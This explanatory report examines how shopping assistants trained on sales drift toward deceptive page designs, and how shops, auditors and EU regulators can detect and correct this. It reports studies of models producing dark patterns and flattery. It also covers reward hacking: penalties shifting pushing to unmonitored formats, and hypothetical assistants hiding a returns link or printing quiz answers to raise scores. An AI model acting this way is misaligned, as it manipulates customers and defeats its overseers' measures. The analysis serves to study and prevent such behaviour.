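Tests that compare versions need fixed user profiles. Otherwise, a June profile that includes another month of clicks would produce different pages even with the May software. The shop could use a blank profile and a few dozen stored ones, and report the results separately.

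### Deceptive designs in generated shop components

The best evidence on what models put into shop interfaces comes from Chen and colleagues. They had four leading 2025 models write 15 kinds of component, such as search panels, shopping carts and membership forms. Each model wrote six versions of each component under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080 components. Four people with backgrounds in interaction design labeled the patterns in the components, and a pattern counted only if at least two of them agreed on it.

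They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components and two or more in 30.6%. The share depended on the instructions:

| Instructions | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Rules about usability, such as clear feedback | 46.7% |
| No stated interest | 52.5% |
| Rules about business results, such as maximising sales and time on the site | 68.3% |

The rise under the business rules was statistically significant, but the fall under the usability rules was not. The models received no new training between conditions. A shop could therefore get more deceptive pages by adding a sentence about sales to its system prompt, so an analyst should rule out a prompt change before blaming the training objective.

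The type of component mattered even more. All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of cancellation forms, but only 5.6% of search panels. The overall rate therefore depends on which components customers' requests call for, just as the share of comparisons depended on customers' devices. Reports should give a separate rate for each type of component.

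The overall rate depends on a broad definition of deception. About a fifth of the instances involved colour, such as a bright red button meant to create urgency, which many people would call ordinary marketing. Other findings are harder to dismiss, including forms that collect personal data without a privacy policy and "cancellation" screens that offer only a pause.

The models' explanations also affected the coding. A red button is more likely to count as manipulative if the model writes that it chose red to create urgency. Two versions could draw identical buttons and get different scores because one version's explanation is more explicit. A shop that uses this method should record whether each finding came from the page, the explanation or both. The same issue weakens the study's comparison with websites designed by people, because the figures for those websites came from an earlier study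 that had no designers' explanations to code. Designs that steer users through layout or colour made up 5.6% of deceptive instances on those websites, against 63.2% for the models.

In a follow-up with six kinds of component and two of the models, the researchers tried three sets of instructions meant to reduce deception. The most successful was a list of 12 rules about human values, such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy. Compared with no stated interest, it lowered the share of deceptive components from 54.2% to 38.9%, though the differences among the five sets of instructions could have been chance (p = .21). The whole drop came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. A shop that relies on such rules should test them again whenever it changes its base model.

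## Deciding whether a shift harms users and how to correct it

Suppose the shop has established that rewarding purchases pushed its assistant toward highlighted comparisons. It still doesn't know whether the comparisons are bad for customers, because a format can raise sales either by helping people understand their options or by steering them toward a particular one.

People who rank chat models also disagree about this. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time because it treats these as "superficial aspects of presentation". Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, does nearly the opposite and counts a format that people vote for as a benefit to them.

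### The case that better formatting helps people

Caoui used Chatbot Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Between the two periods, the share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%, and the average number of bold passages per answer rose from about 6 to 18.

The study estimates how much users value an answer by adding up contributions from the model's capabilities, such as its benchmark scores, and from the answer's tone, readability and formatting. These contributions can vary by request and by person. On average, a table added 0.21 to an answer's value, enough to win about 55% of decided votes against an otherwise identical answer. Tables helped most with requests for information or practical advice. In writing tasks, they had little effect or made answers less attractive.

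To find out what such changes were worth, Caoui calculated the value to users of the models on the market in July 2024 and in July 2025. The next step was to recalculate the 2025 value as if every model still had the average tone, readability and formatting of 2024. The part of the gain that remained was due to better capabilities, and the part that disappeared was due to style:

| | Users pick the best model for each request | Users stay with one company |
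|---|---|---|
| Total gain in value | 38% | 54% |
| Share of the gain due to style | 39% | 42% |
| Style's share for practical guidance | 44% | 47% |
| Style's share for coding | 29% | 32% |

A survey estimated that chat assistants were worth $98 a month to the average American user in 2024. On that basis, the total gain is worth $37 to $53 a month, of which style accounts for roughly $15 to $22.

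Formatting alone accounts for less than this because "style" here includes length, which had a larger effect than any single formatting feature. A longer answer may also be better because it is more complete. Caoui acknowledges this and refers to a version that counts length as a capability, but the appendix for that version is empty in the December 2025 draft. Arena's users are also more technical than most people and may notice formatting more, so the gains could be overestimates.

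Some support comes from outside chat. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a single bestseller list, though some consumers gained much more than others.

### Why winning votes may not mean helping

Caoui estimates welfare from votes, so anything that wins votes counts as a benefit. Arena users vote after reading an answer but usually before acting on it. An attractive table that recommends the wrong laptop would therefore raise estimated welfare as much as one that recommends the right laptop.

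The measure is also partly circular, like OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update. LMArena has told its users that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained". If companies trained their 2025 models to win votes like these, estimated welfare would have risen whether the models learned to explain things better or to flatter people more.

The gains may still be real. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after releasing GPT-5 because some users still preferred its style. Many of them had presumably used it for months, so they weren't reacting to a first impression. But people who enjoy flattery would also ask for a flattering model back, so lasting attachment doesn't prove the gains are real either.

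Clicks are probably a worse guide than votes. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

### Does the choice reverse?

One test is to present the same options in another way and see whether people still choose the same one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to do this even when each person sees only one version. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. Suppose a default never drives anyone away from the option it favours. Then 40% would agree under either rule, 35% would refuse under either rule, and 25% would follow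 the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40/75) prefer to share their data.

The shop could apply this to its "top pick" box. It would show every customer the same table of four laptops and randomly put the box around laptop B or laptop D, which earns the shop more. Suppose 20% of buyers choose D when the box is around B, and 45% choose it when the box is around D. A quarter of buyers follow the box. Of the rest, only 20/75, or 27%, prefer D. If the assistant always boxed D, 45% of buyers would take it home. (The calculation works only if moving the box doesn't change who buys. If some customers avoid whatever a shop promotes, 27% is too high.)

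Consistent buyers may not have the same preferences as other buyers. In workplace pension data, Goldin and Reck found a strong link between employees' sensitivity to the default and whether they wanted to enrol. Without further assumptions, the shop can conclude only that between 20% and 45% of all its buyers prefer D.

This test also can't detect a bias that both versions share. If every side-by-side table makes people overrate extra memory, moving the box won't reveal it. Comparing the plain list with the table is harder to interpret because the two formats make different things easy to see. A reversal could mean that customers learned something, as Hsee's students did when they saw both dictionaries. Moving the box avoids this problem because the facts and the layout stay the same.

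### Do later outcomes get worse?

Returns, cancellations and complaints reflect people's experience with what they chose, but they miss unhappy customers who don't bother to send a laptop back, so the shop should also ask about regret. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines regret as the loss a person feels when the chosen option turns out worse than one they passed up. A month after the sale, the shop could show a random sample of buyers the original four laptops in a plain list and ask which they would choose now.

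Comprehension is quicker to measure. Right after customers choose, the shop could ask some of them which laptop was lightest and what the cheapest one lacked. If customers who saw the comparison table answer better than those who saw the list, the table is probably helping them understand their options. A worse score is worrying if regret also rises, but it is harder to interpret on its own, because someone who relies on a good recommendation may reasonably ignore the other three laptops.

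### Do people keep the format once they know what it does?

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, come closest to testing this for chat assistants. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair using a manipulative technique. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of the 374 comparisons, but still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 (18%) of those 310.

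After recognising the technique, only 1 of 31 participants preferred the reply with unrequested product recommendations, while 8 of 25 preferred the one with excessive flattery. Only 17 people noticed the flattery, according to another part of the study, so the 25 may include some who recognised it only after the interviewer explained it. Just 19 of the 34 noticed needless padding in a reply. Customers are even less likely to object to a subtle format if nobody points it out.

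These results concern wording and tone, and the participants judged invented conversations. To test a layout, the shop could tell a random group of customers how it chooses the laptop in the box, then ask whether they want the box. It should require a choice, because many people will leave the box on without thinking if it's on by default.

People may also keep a format even if it is harmful. Shi and colleagues found that some participants liked a reply that summarised a paywalled article, even though they thought this could be bad for others. The test is therefore useful for checking whether informed people accept a format, but it doesn't show that the format benefits them.

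### When sales and returns both rise

Suppose the shop randomly shows 100,000 customers the list and another 100,000 the highlighted comparison:

| | List | Comparison | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3,000 | 3,300 | +300 ± 156 |
| Returns | 240 | 460 | +220 ± 52 |
| Laptops kept | 2,760 | 2,840 | +80 ± 147 |

The comparison clearly produces more sales and more returns, but it may not increase how many laptops people keep. If the middle figures are right, there are 2.75 extra returns for each extra laptop kept.

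The share of sales that end in a return rises from 8% to 14%, but this doesn't show that the comparison made the same people choose worse. Perhaps it persuaded 300 hesitant customers to try a laptop, and 220 of them sent it back. In that case it did little harm beyond some wasted time. Or perhaps the box led people who would have bought anyway to the wrong machine. That would be worse, because some of them will have kept a laptop that doesn't suit them. The other tests can help the shop decide:

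| When the box moves | Comprehension | Once customers know how the box works | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few choices change | Better than with the list | Most keep it | The comparison helps, and more people try a laptop | Keep it and look into the reasons for returns |
| Many choices change | Better | Most turn it off | The table helps but the box steers | Keep the table and drop the box |
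| Many choices change | Worse | Most turn it off | The format mainly steers | Go back to the list |
| Few choices change | Worse | Most keep it | The table is confusing or leaves out something important | Redesign the table and test it again |
| Results conflict or are too uncertain | – | – | Unknown | Show the comparison to a random half of customers and collect more data |

The boundary between "few" and "many" is a judgement, and the shop should set it before seeing the results. No published study seems to have run all of these tests on one presentation format.

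### Corrections and their costs

*Rollback* means going back to an earlier version. It is the quickest remedy and works even if the shop doesn't know which part of the new version caused the harm, but it also removes every improvement made since. The data from the bad period remain, so the next version may relearn the same behavior unless the shop excludes those sessions from training.

*A limit on a format's share* is less drastic. If the shop caps the comparison at half of its customers and the extra sales turn out to be good for them, it loses about 1.5 useful sales per 1,000 customers, but enough customers still see the list for the shop to keep measuring the difference. The shop has to pick that half at random, because a system trained on purchases will otherwise show the comparison to the half it influences most, which may be the half that is easiest to mislead.

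*Removing a format from the menu* works reliably when the menu is short, but it also takes the format away from customers who benefited from it. A model that composes its own screens may rebuild the format from other parts.

*Adjusting the reward for format* keeps the format available while reducing the incentive to use it. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to stop rewarding chat assistants for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two common methods: balancing the training data by length, and splitting the reward into separate scores for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on requests where people preferred the longer answer. A shop that penalised all tables could similarly fail customers who need one.

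The adjustment may also assume the wrong relationship between length and reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the length bias is nonlinear, so a fixed penalty per word would overcorrect some answers and undercorrect others. However, *One Bias After Another* reports a correction that reduced the biases it targeted without making the reward worse.

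*Long-term outcomes in the objective*, such as the 12-week spending measure Amazon tested for its search pages, address the cause more directly. But they are slow to measure and noisy, and they can reward the wrong behavior. If the shop subtracts returns from the reward and the assistant also controls the help pages, the easiest way for the assistant to score well may be to make the returns link hard to find.

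*User settings* let people choose their own formatting, which is useful because tastes differ so much. Caoui estimates that formatting preferences vary more between people than between requests. If those preferences follow a bell curve, as Caoui assumes, a table makes the average answer less valuable to about 40% of users, even though it raises the average value across all users. The drawback of settings is that users have to find them and know what they want.

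Without a setting, people can influence a system only through their behaviour, which can be a burden. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music for work but listens longer to other music. Suppose they listen for 40 minutes when the music is calm and 60 when it is lively. By the paper's formula, a service that maximises listening time will keep offering lively music unless they refuse it more than a third of the time.

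A recommender may learn from the correction itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a 2022 field experiment in which a large Chinese short-video platform tried to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. The paper's explanation is that the system learned that some viewers liked celebrity videos and showed those viewers more of them. The paper describes this as a better match between viewers and content, although the campaign was meant to get people to bed. Whether the rise in engagement counts as a benefit or a failure depends on which goal the analyst uses to judge it.

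### How a penalty can move the problem

Suppose a shop's assistant can show a plain table, put a box around one laptop, or make one laptop's picture much larger. The box and the large picture both draw attention to a single machine. The shop monitors boxes but has never thought to measure picture size. If the assistant starts with equal probabilities and training reaches the optimum described earlier, each format's share is proportional to exp(score/η). With η set to 1, a penalty of 3 on the box has this effect:

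| Format | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 0 | 3% | 0 | 7% |
| Box | 3 | 60% | 0 | 7% |
| Large picture | 2.5 | 37% | 2.5 | 86% |

The dashboard would show that boxes fell from 60% of screens to 7%, but the share of screens that push one laptop only fell from 97% to 93%. The penalty made using boxes less rewarding but did not change the reward for pushing a laptop.

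*Reward Bias Substitution* describes this problem in chat assistants. It occurs only when a reward model relies on several correlated features, each a partial sign of quality. When developers penalise length, training is most likely to shift toward sycophancy and expressed confidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes other ways to exploit the same weakness, such as padding answers with repetition, complex formatting and empty phrases. This research concerns text, so applying it to layouts is an extrapolation, but a page has at least as many features that could replace a penalised one.

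Correcting more features at once still leaves the ones nobody has identified. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation without ending it, because the models often share the same errors. After any penalty, the shop should rerun the search for unlisted features and check whether customers' choices have changed. If boxes disappear but D still sells just as well, something else is probably promoting it.

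### Measures to keep out of training

A shop that finds its comprehension quiz useful may be tempted to add the scores to the assistant's reward. The assistant could then learn to print the quiz answers in large type. Scores would rise, but they would no longer measure whether customers understood the rest of the page.

The shop should train on some measures and reserve others for checking the result. For example, it could train on 30-day returns and reserve the comprehension quiz, the regret survey and the moving-box test. The drawback is that the assistant gets no direct help in improving the reserved measures. Changing the quiz questions regularly also makes them harder to learn indirectly.

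A team can undo this separation without changing the training code if it uses the reserved measures to choose releases. If it builds 20 equally good versions and launches the one with the best quiz score, that score will overstate the version's quality by almost 1.9 standard errors on average, just by chance. Doing this for every release amounts to training on the quiz slowly and by hand. It is safer to use the reserved measures mainly to block releases that make customers worse off, and to retest the chosen version on customers whose results weren't used to choose it.

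## What outside auditors and regulators can see

The company holds most of the evidence needed to explain a shift in formats: the stored contexts, the propensities, the old versions of the policy and the rewards. People outside see only screens. Suppose a consumer group suspects that the laptop shop's assistant now shows too many highlighted comparisons. The group can collect screens in three ways, but none reveals which other formats were available or what the shop trained the assistant to increase.

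### Collecting screens from outside

| Method | What it captures | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-prompt panel: the same requests on a schedule | Changes in the answers to those requests | Random outputs; requests that real customers rarely make |
| Automated test accounts: programs that log in as invented customers | Differences between kinds of customer | A/B tests; histories unlike those of real customers |
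| Donated data: conversations or screenshots that customers share | What real people saw, personalisation included | Volunteers who differ from other customers; changes in who volunteers |

Feedback Forensics used fixed prompts to compare named versions, but a panel can also follow one product from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites work by Cen and colleagues, who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found gradual drift and sudden changes, some of which matched known updates while others had no known explanation.

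The main difficulty for a panel is that outputs vary randomly. In another study that Vasilyev cites, Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots the same prompts in new chats, and the accuracy of the answers varied for up to 53% of the prompts. If the shop's assistant shows comparisons 30% of the time and the group sends 20 requests once each, the measured share could easily be between 10% and 50%. Sending each request ten times narrows this to about 24% to 36%.

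A/B tests also make test accounts less reliable. Suppose the shop tries a new format policy on 5% of its accounts. With ten test accounts, an auditor has a 60% chance of missing the trial, and would need 59 for a 95% chance of having at least one account in it. If the auditor has only one account and it lands in the trial, the assistant will seem to have switched to comparisons overnight, although 95% of customers saw no change.

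Personalisation is another problem, because a test account accumulates clicks that can change the formats it is shown. Outsiders can't load a fixed user profile as the shop can, but they can open new accounts every month and run the same script on them. A difference between the formats shown to January's and June's new accounts could still come from an A/B test.

Of these methods, only donated data can cover months before anyone thought to look, because customers can share old conversations. But the mix of volunteers may change from month to month. The group can use Kitagawa's method to correct for changes in the mix of devices, but it won't have all the other information the assistant had about each customer.

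### An unannounced change in Claude Sonnet 5

Vasilyev's panel shows how much an outsider can find out. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups from three companies to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. Each score came with a comment of at most 100 characters. The panel ran twice a day through the ordinary chat interfaces, in a fresh temporary chat each time.

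Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end. Claude Sonnet 5 answered January 2026 on 23 days and August 2026 on six. It gave both answers on one other day, which Vasilyev left out. The answers to the main questions differed between the two groups of days:

| Daily average | Six "August" days | 23 "January" days | p |
|---|---|---|---|
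| Comment length, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 | < .0001 |
| Size of the reforms' effects (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.67 | .0004 |
| How contested the reforms are (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.78 | < .0001 |
| Presidential actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% | .0203 |

The p-values come from an *exact permutation test*, which assumes that the cutoff answer is unrelated to the comments. Under that assumption, any six of the 29 days were equally likely to be the "August" days. There are 475,020 ways to choose six days from 29, and for each one a program calculates the difference in average comment length between those six days and the other 23. The p-value is the share of choices that give a difference, in either direction, at least as large as the actual 11.5 characters. Fewer than 48 of the 475,020 choices gave a difference that large.

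This test suits outside audits because it doesn't require comment lengths to follow a bell curve. It also treats each day as one observation instead of counting its 110 comments separately, which matters because a change in the service would affect all of a day's comments together. But it needs enough days to produce a low p-value. If two days out of five look different, there are only ten ways to choose two days from five, so the p-value can't fall below .1.

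The very small p-values depend on treating the days as interchangeable. The six "August" days all fell within one week, and neighbouring days may be alike for other reasons. A stricter test would keep the pattern of "August" days intact and slide it around the month, but that allows only about 30 positions, so its p-value could never be much below .03. On one day in the middle of that week, Sonnet 5 again answered January. Comment length and the contestedness scores both returned to their usual levels that day and moved away again the next. This is the best evidence against the worry about neighbouring days, because a slow trend wouldn't reverse for a single day.

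Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name on those days. A different model, a new system prompt or a trial on some accounts could each have changed both the comments and the cutoff answer, so the test can't narrow this down further. The model wasn't the released Sonnet 5.5, which gave a cutoff of June 2026. Even an outsider who knew the model was new couldn't tell from the comments whether its reward, its example answers or something else had made them longer.

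The panel showed two other changes. Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September, and the average comment on presidential actions grew from 30.8 to 89.5 characters. Mistral was moving accounts in phases, so a tester with another account might have dated the same change differently. Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A monitor that tracked only comment length and the cutoff answer would have missed this, because neither changed. Vasilyev chose these five days from the scores, so testing them against the other days would have been circular. The test instead compared all days before the release with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

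A study of formats would need to change two features of the design. The prompts required one line per item in a fixed layout, and Vasilyev repeated any run that broke it, so the panel couldn't have detected a move toward tables. The order of the items also changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day. Scores for the presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within a day, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to the new order. A panel of laptop requests should keep the order fixed throughout or shuffle it for every run.

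### A taxonomy of dark patterns as a coding scheme

An outside auditor also needs a list of things to count. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit organisation, published one in May 2026. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. The result is 37 patterns in five categories. The table gives one pattern from each category, with a suggestion for how an auditor might count it:

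| Category | Example of a pattern | Possible count |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Default sharing | Data-sharing settings already on at sign-up |
| Informationally misleading design | Reduced friction | Relative size of the buttons for staying and leaving |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Infinite scrolling | Answers that end with a teaser |
| False social and emotional connection | Confirm-shaming | Replies to a goodbye that induce guilt |
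| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Disguised ads | Paid recommendations without a label |

Some of the examples are directly about presentation. For example, after a long session, ChatGPT shows a pop-up that suggests taking a break. The button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to leave is small plain text that reads "This was helpful". The taxonomy also suits learned formats because it includes patterns that no designer intended.

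The taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues has several weaknesses as a measure of change over time. It lists patterns that could occur, including charging users to avoid losing something they already have, which they note has not yet appeared in chatbots. They describe their examples as indicative rather than reproducible, so an auditor has no rates from May 2026 to compare with later ones. Some patterns also depend on a judgement about degree. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues treat this as drawing out personal data, but they acknowledge that such questions can be useful.

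*DarkBench* has only six categories, but its 660 fixed prompts let an auditor repeat the same test on each new version. It scores the text of replies, so it would miss the black button. An auditor could take a few patterns from the taxonomy, write a strict rule for identifying each one, and count how often they appear in responses to a fixed set of requests. A study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, which Joshi and colleagues cite, shows that this can work. It found that when users tried to leave, the chatbots appealed to guilt or fear of missing out 37% of the time, and someone could repeat that measurement next year.

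### What EU law covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online services. Its Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Online platforms are services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish what their users supply. A shop that sells its own laptops isn't an online platform and falls under the older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive instead. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that this directive or the EU's data protection law already covers.

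Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The DSA's definition of a recommender system includes software that decides the order or prominence of information, so it covers some presentation formats. But platforms have to disclose only their most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, not how often they show each format.

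Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, every year they must assess the systemic risks from their design and algorithms and pay for an independent audit. The Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties don't yet apply in December 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status.

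It is unsettled whether the duties extend to ordinary chat. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, but in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't count, an auditor might be able to examine how ChatGPT formats search results but not how it formats advice it gives without searching.

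A very large service has to open its data to four groups, on different terms:

| Who | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work and how the company tests them | They may use the data only to check compliance |
| Independent auditors | All relevant data and premises | The company can remove confidential parts from the public report |
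| Vetted researchers | Data for research on systemic risks in the EU | The company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets |
| Other qualifying researchers | Data that anyone can see in the interface | Most chatbot answers appear only in private conversations |

The rules for vetted researchers come closest to providing what attribution needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists examples of data these researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests on new features. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this kind of access to study whether Google takes clicks away from news sites by presenting generated answers, called AI Overviews,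 in its search results.

Access is slow and uncertain, however. A national regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request, and can extend the deadline. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this research. A study must also concern a systemic risk, such as harm to minors or to users' well-being, so wanting to know why tables have become more common wouldn't be enough.

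### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly to the laptop shop. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and ban manipulative interfaces for every business that sells to consumers, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026). The banned practices would include false claims of scarcity and add-ons with the box already ticked. A companion proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

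Another provision is more useful for explaining drift. According to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a judge or authority could require a business to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumers' behaviour. This could include the results of any randomised test the shop has run on its "top pick" box.

The proposal also covers assistants that make purchases for people. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, and then get the consumer's confirmation. This disclosure could reveal that payment was a motive for highlighting a laptop, but not that the assistant had learned from ordinary sales to prefer a highlighted box.

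None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and no date has been set for that. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

### Whether companies must keep the evidence

The DSA doesn't require any company to keep format logs, propensities or old model versions. It does require very large services to keep, for three years, the documents that support their risk assessments. If OpenAI tested highlighted tables as part of an assessment, it would have to keep the documents from that test, but the DSA doesn't require it to run such a test. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not to ordinary shopping assistants.

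This gap weakens the right of access. Article 40, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, lets a company ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request because it doesn't have the data. The delegated regulation gives the non-existence of the data as an example of a valid reason. A company that never recorded its propensities could therefore truthfully say it has none to share.

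The European Commission can order a very large service to retain documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms. But such an order can't recover a model that the company has already deleted, so a regulator who wants to explain a shift in formats has to issue the order before the shift happens.
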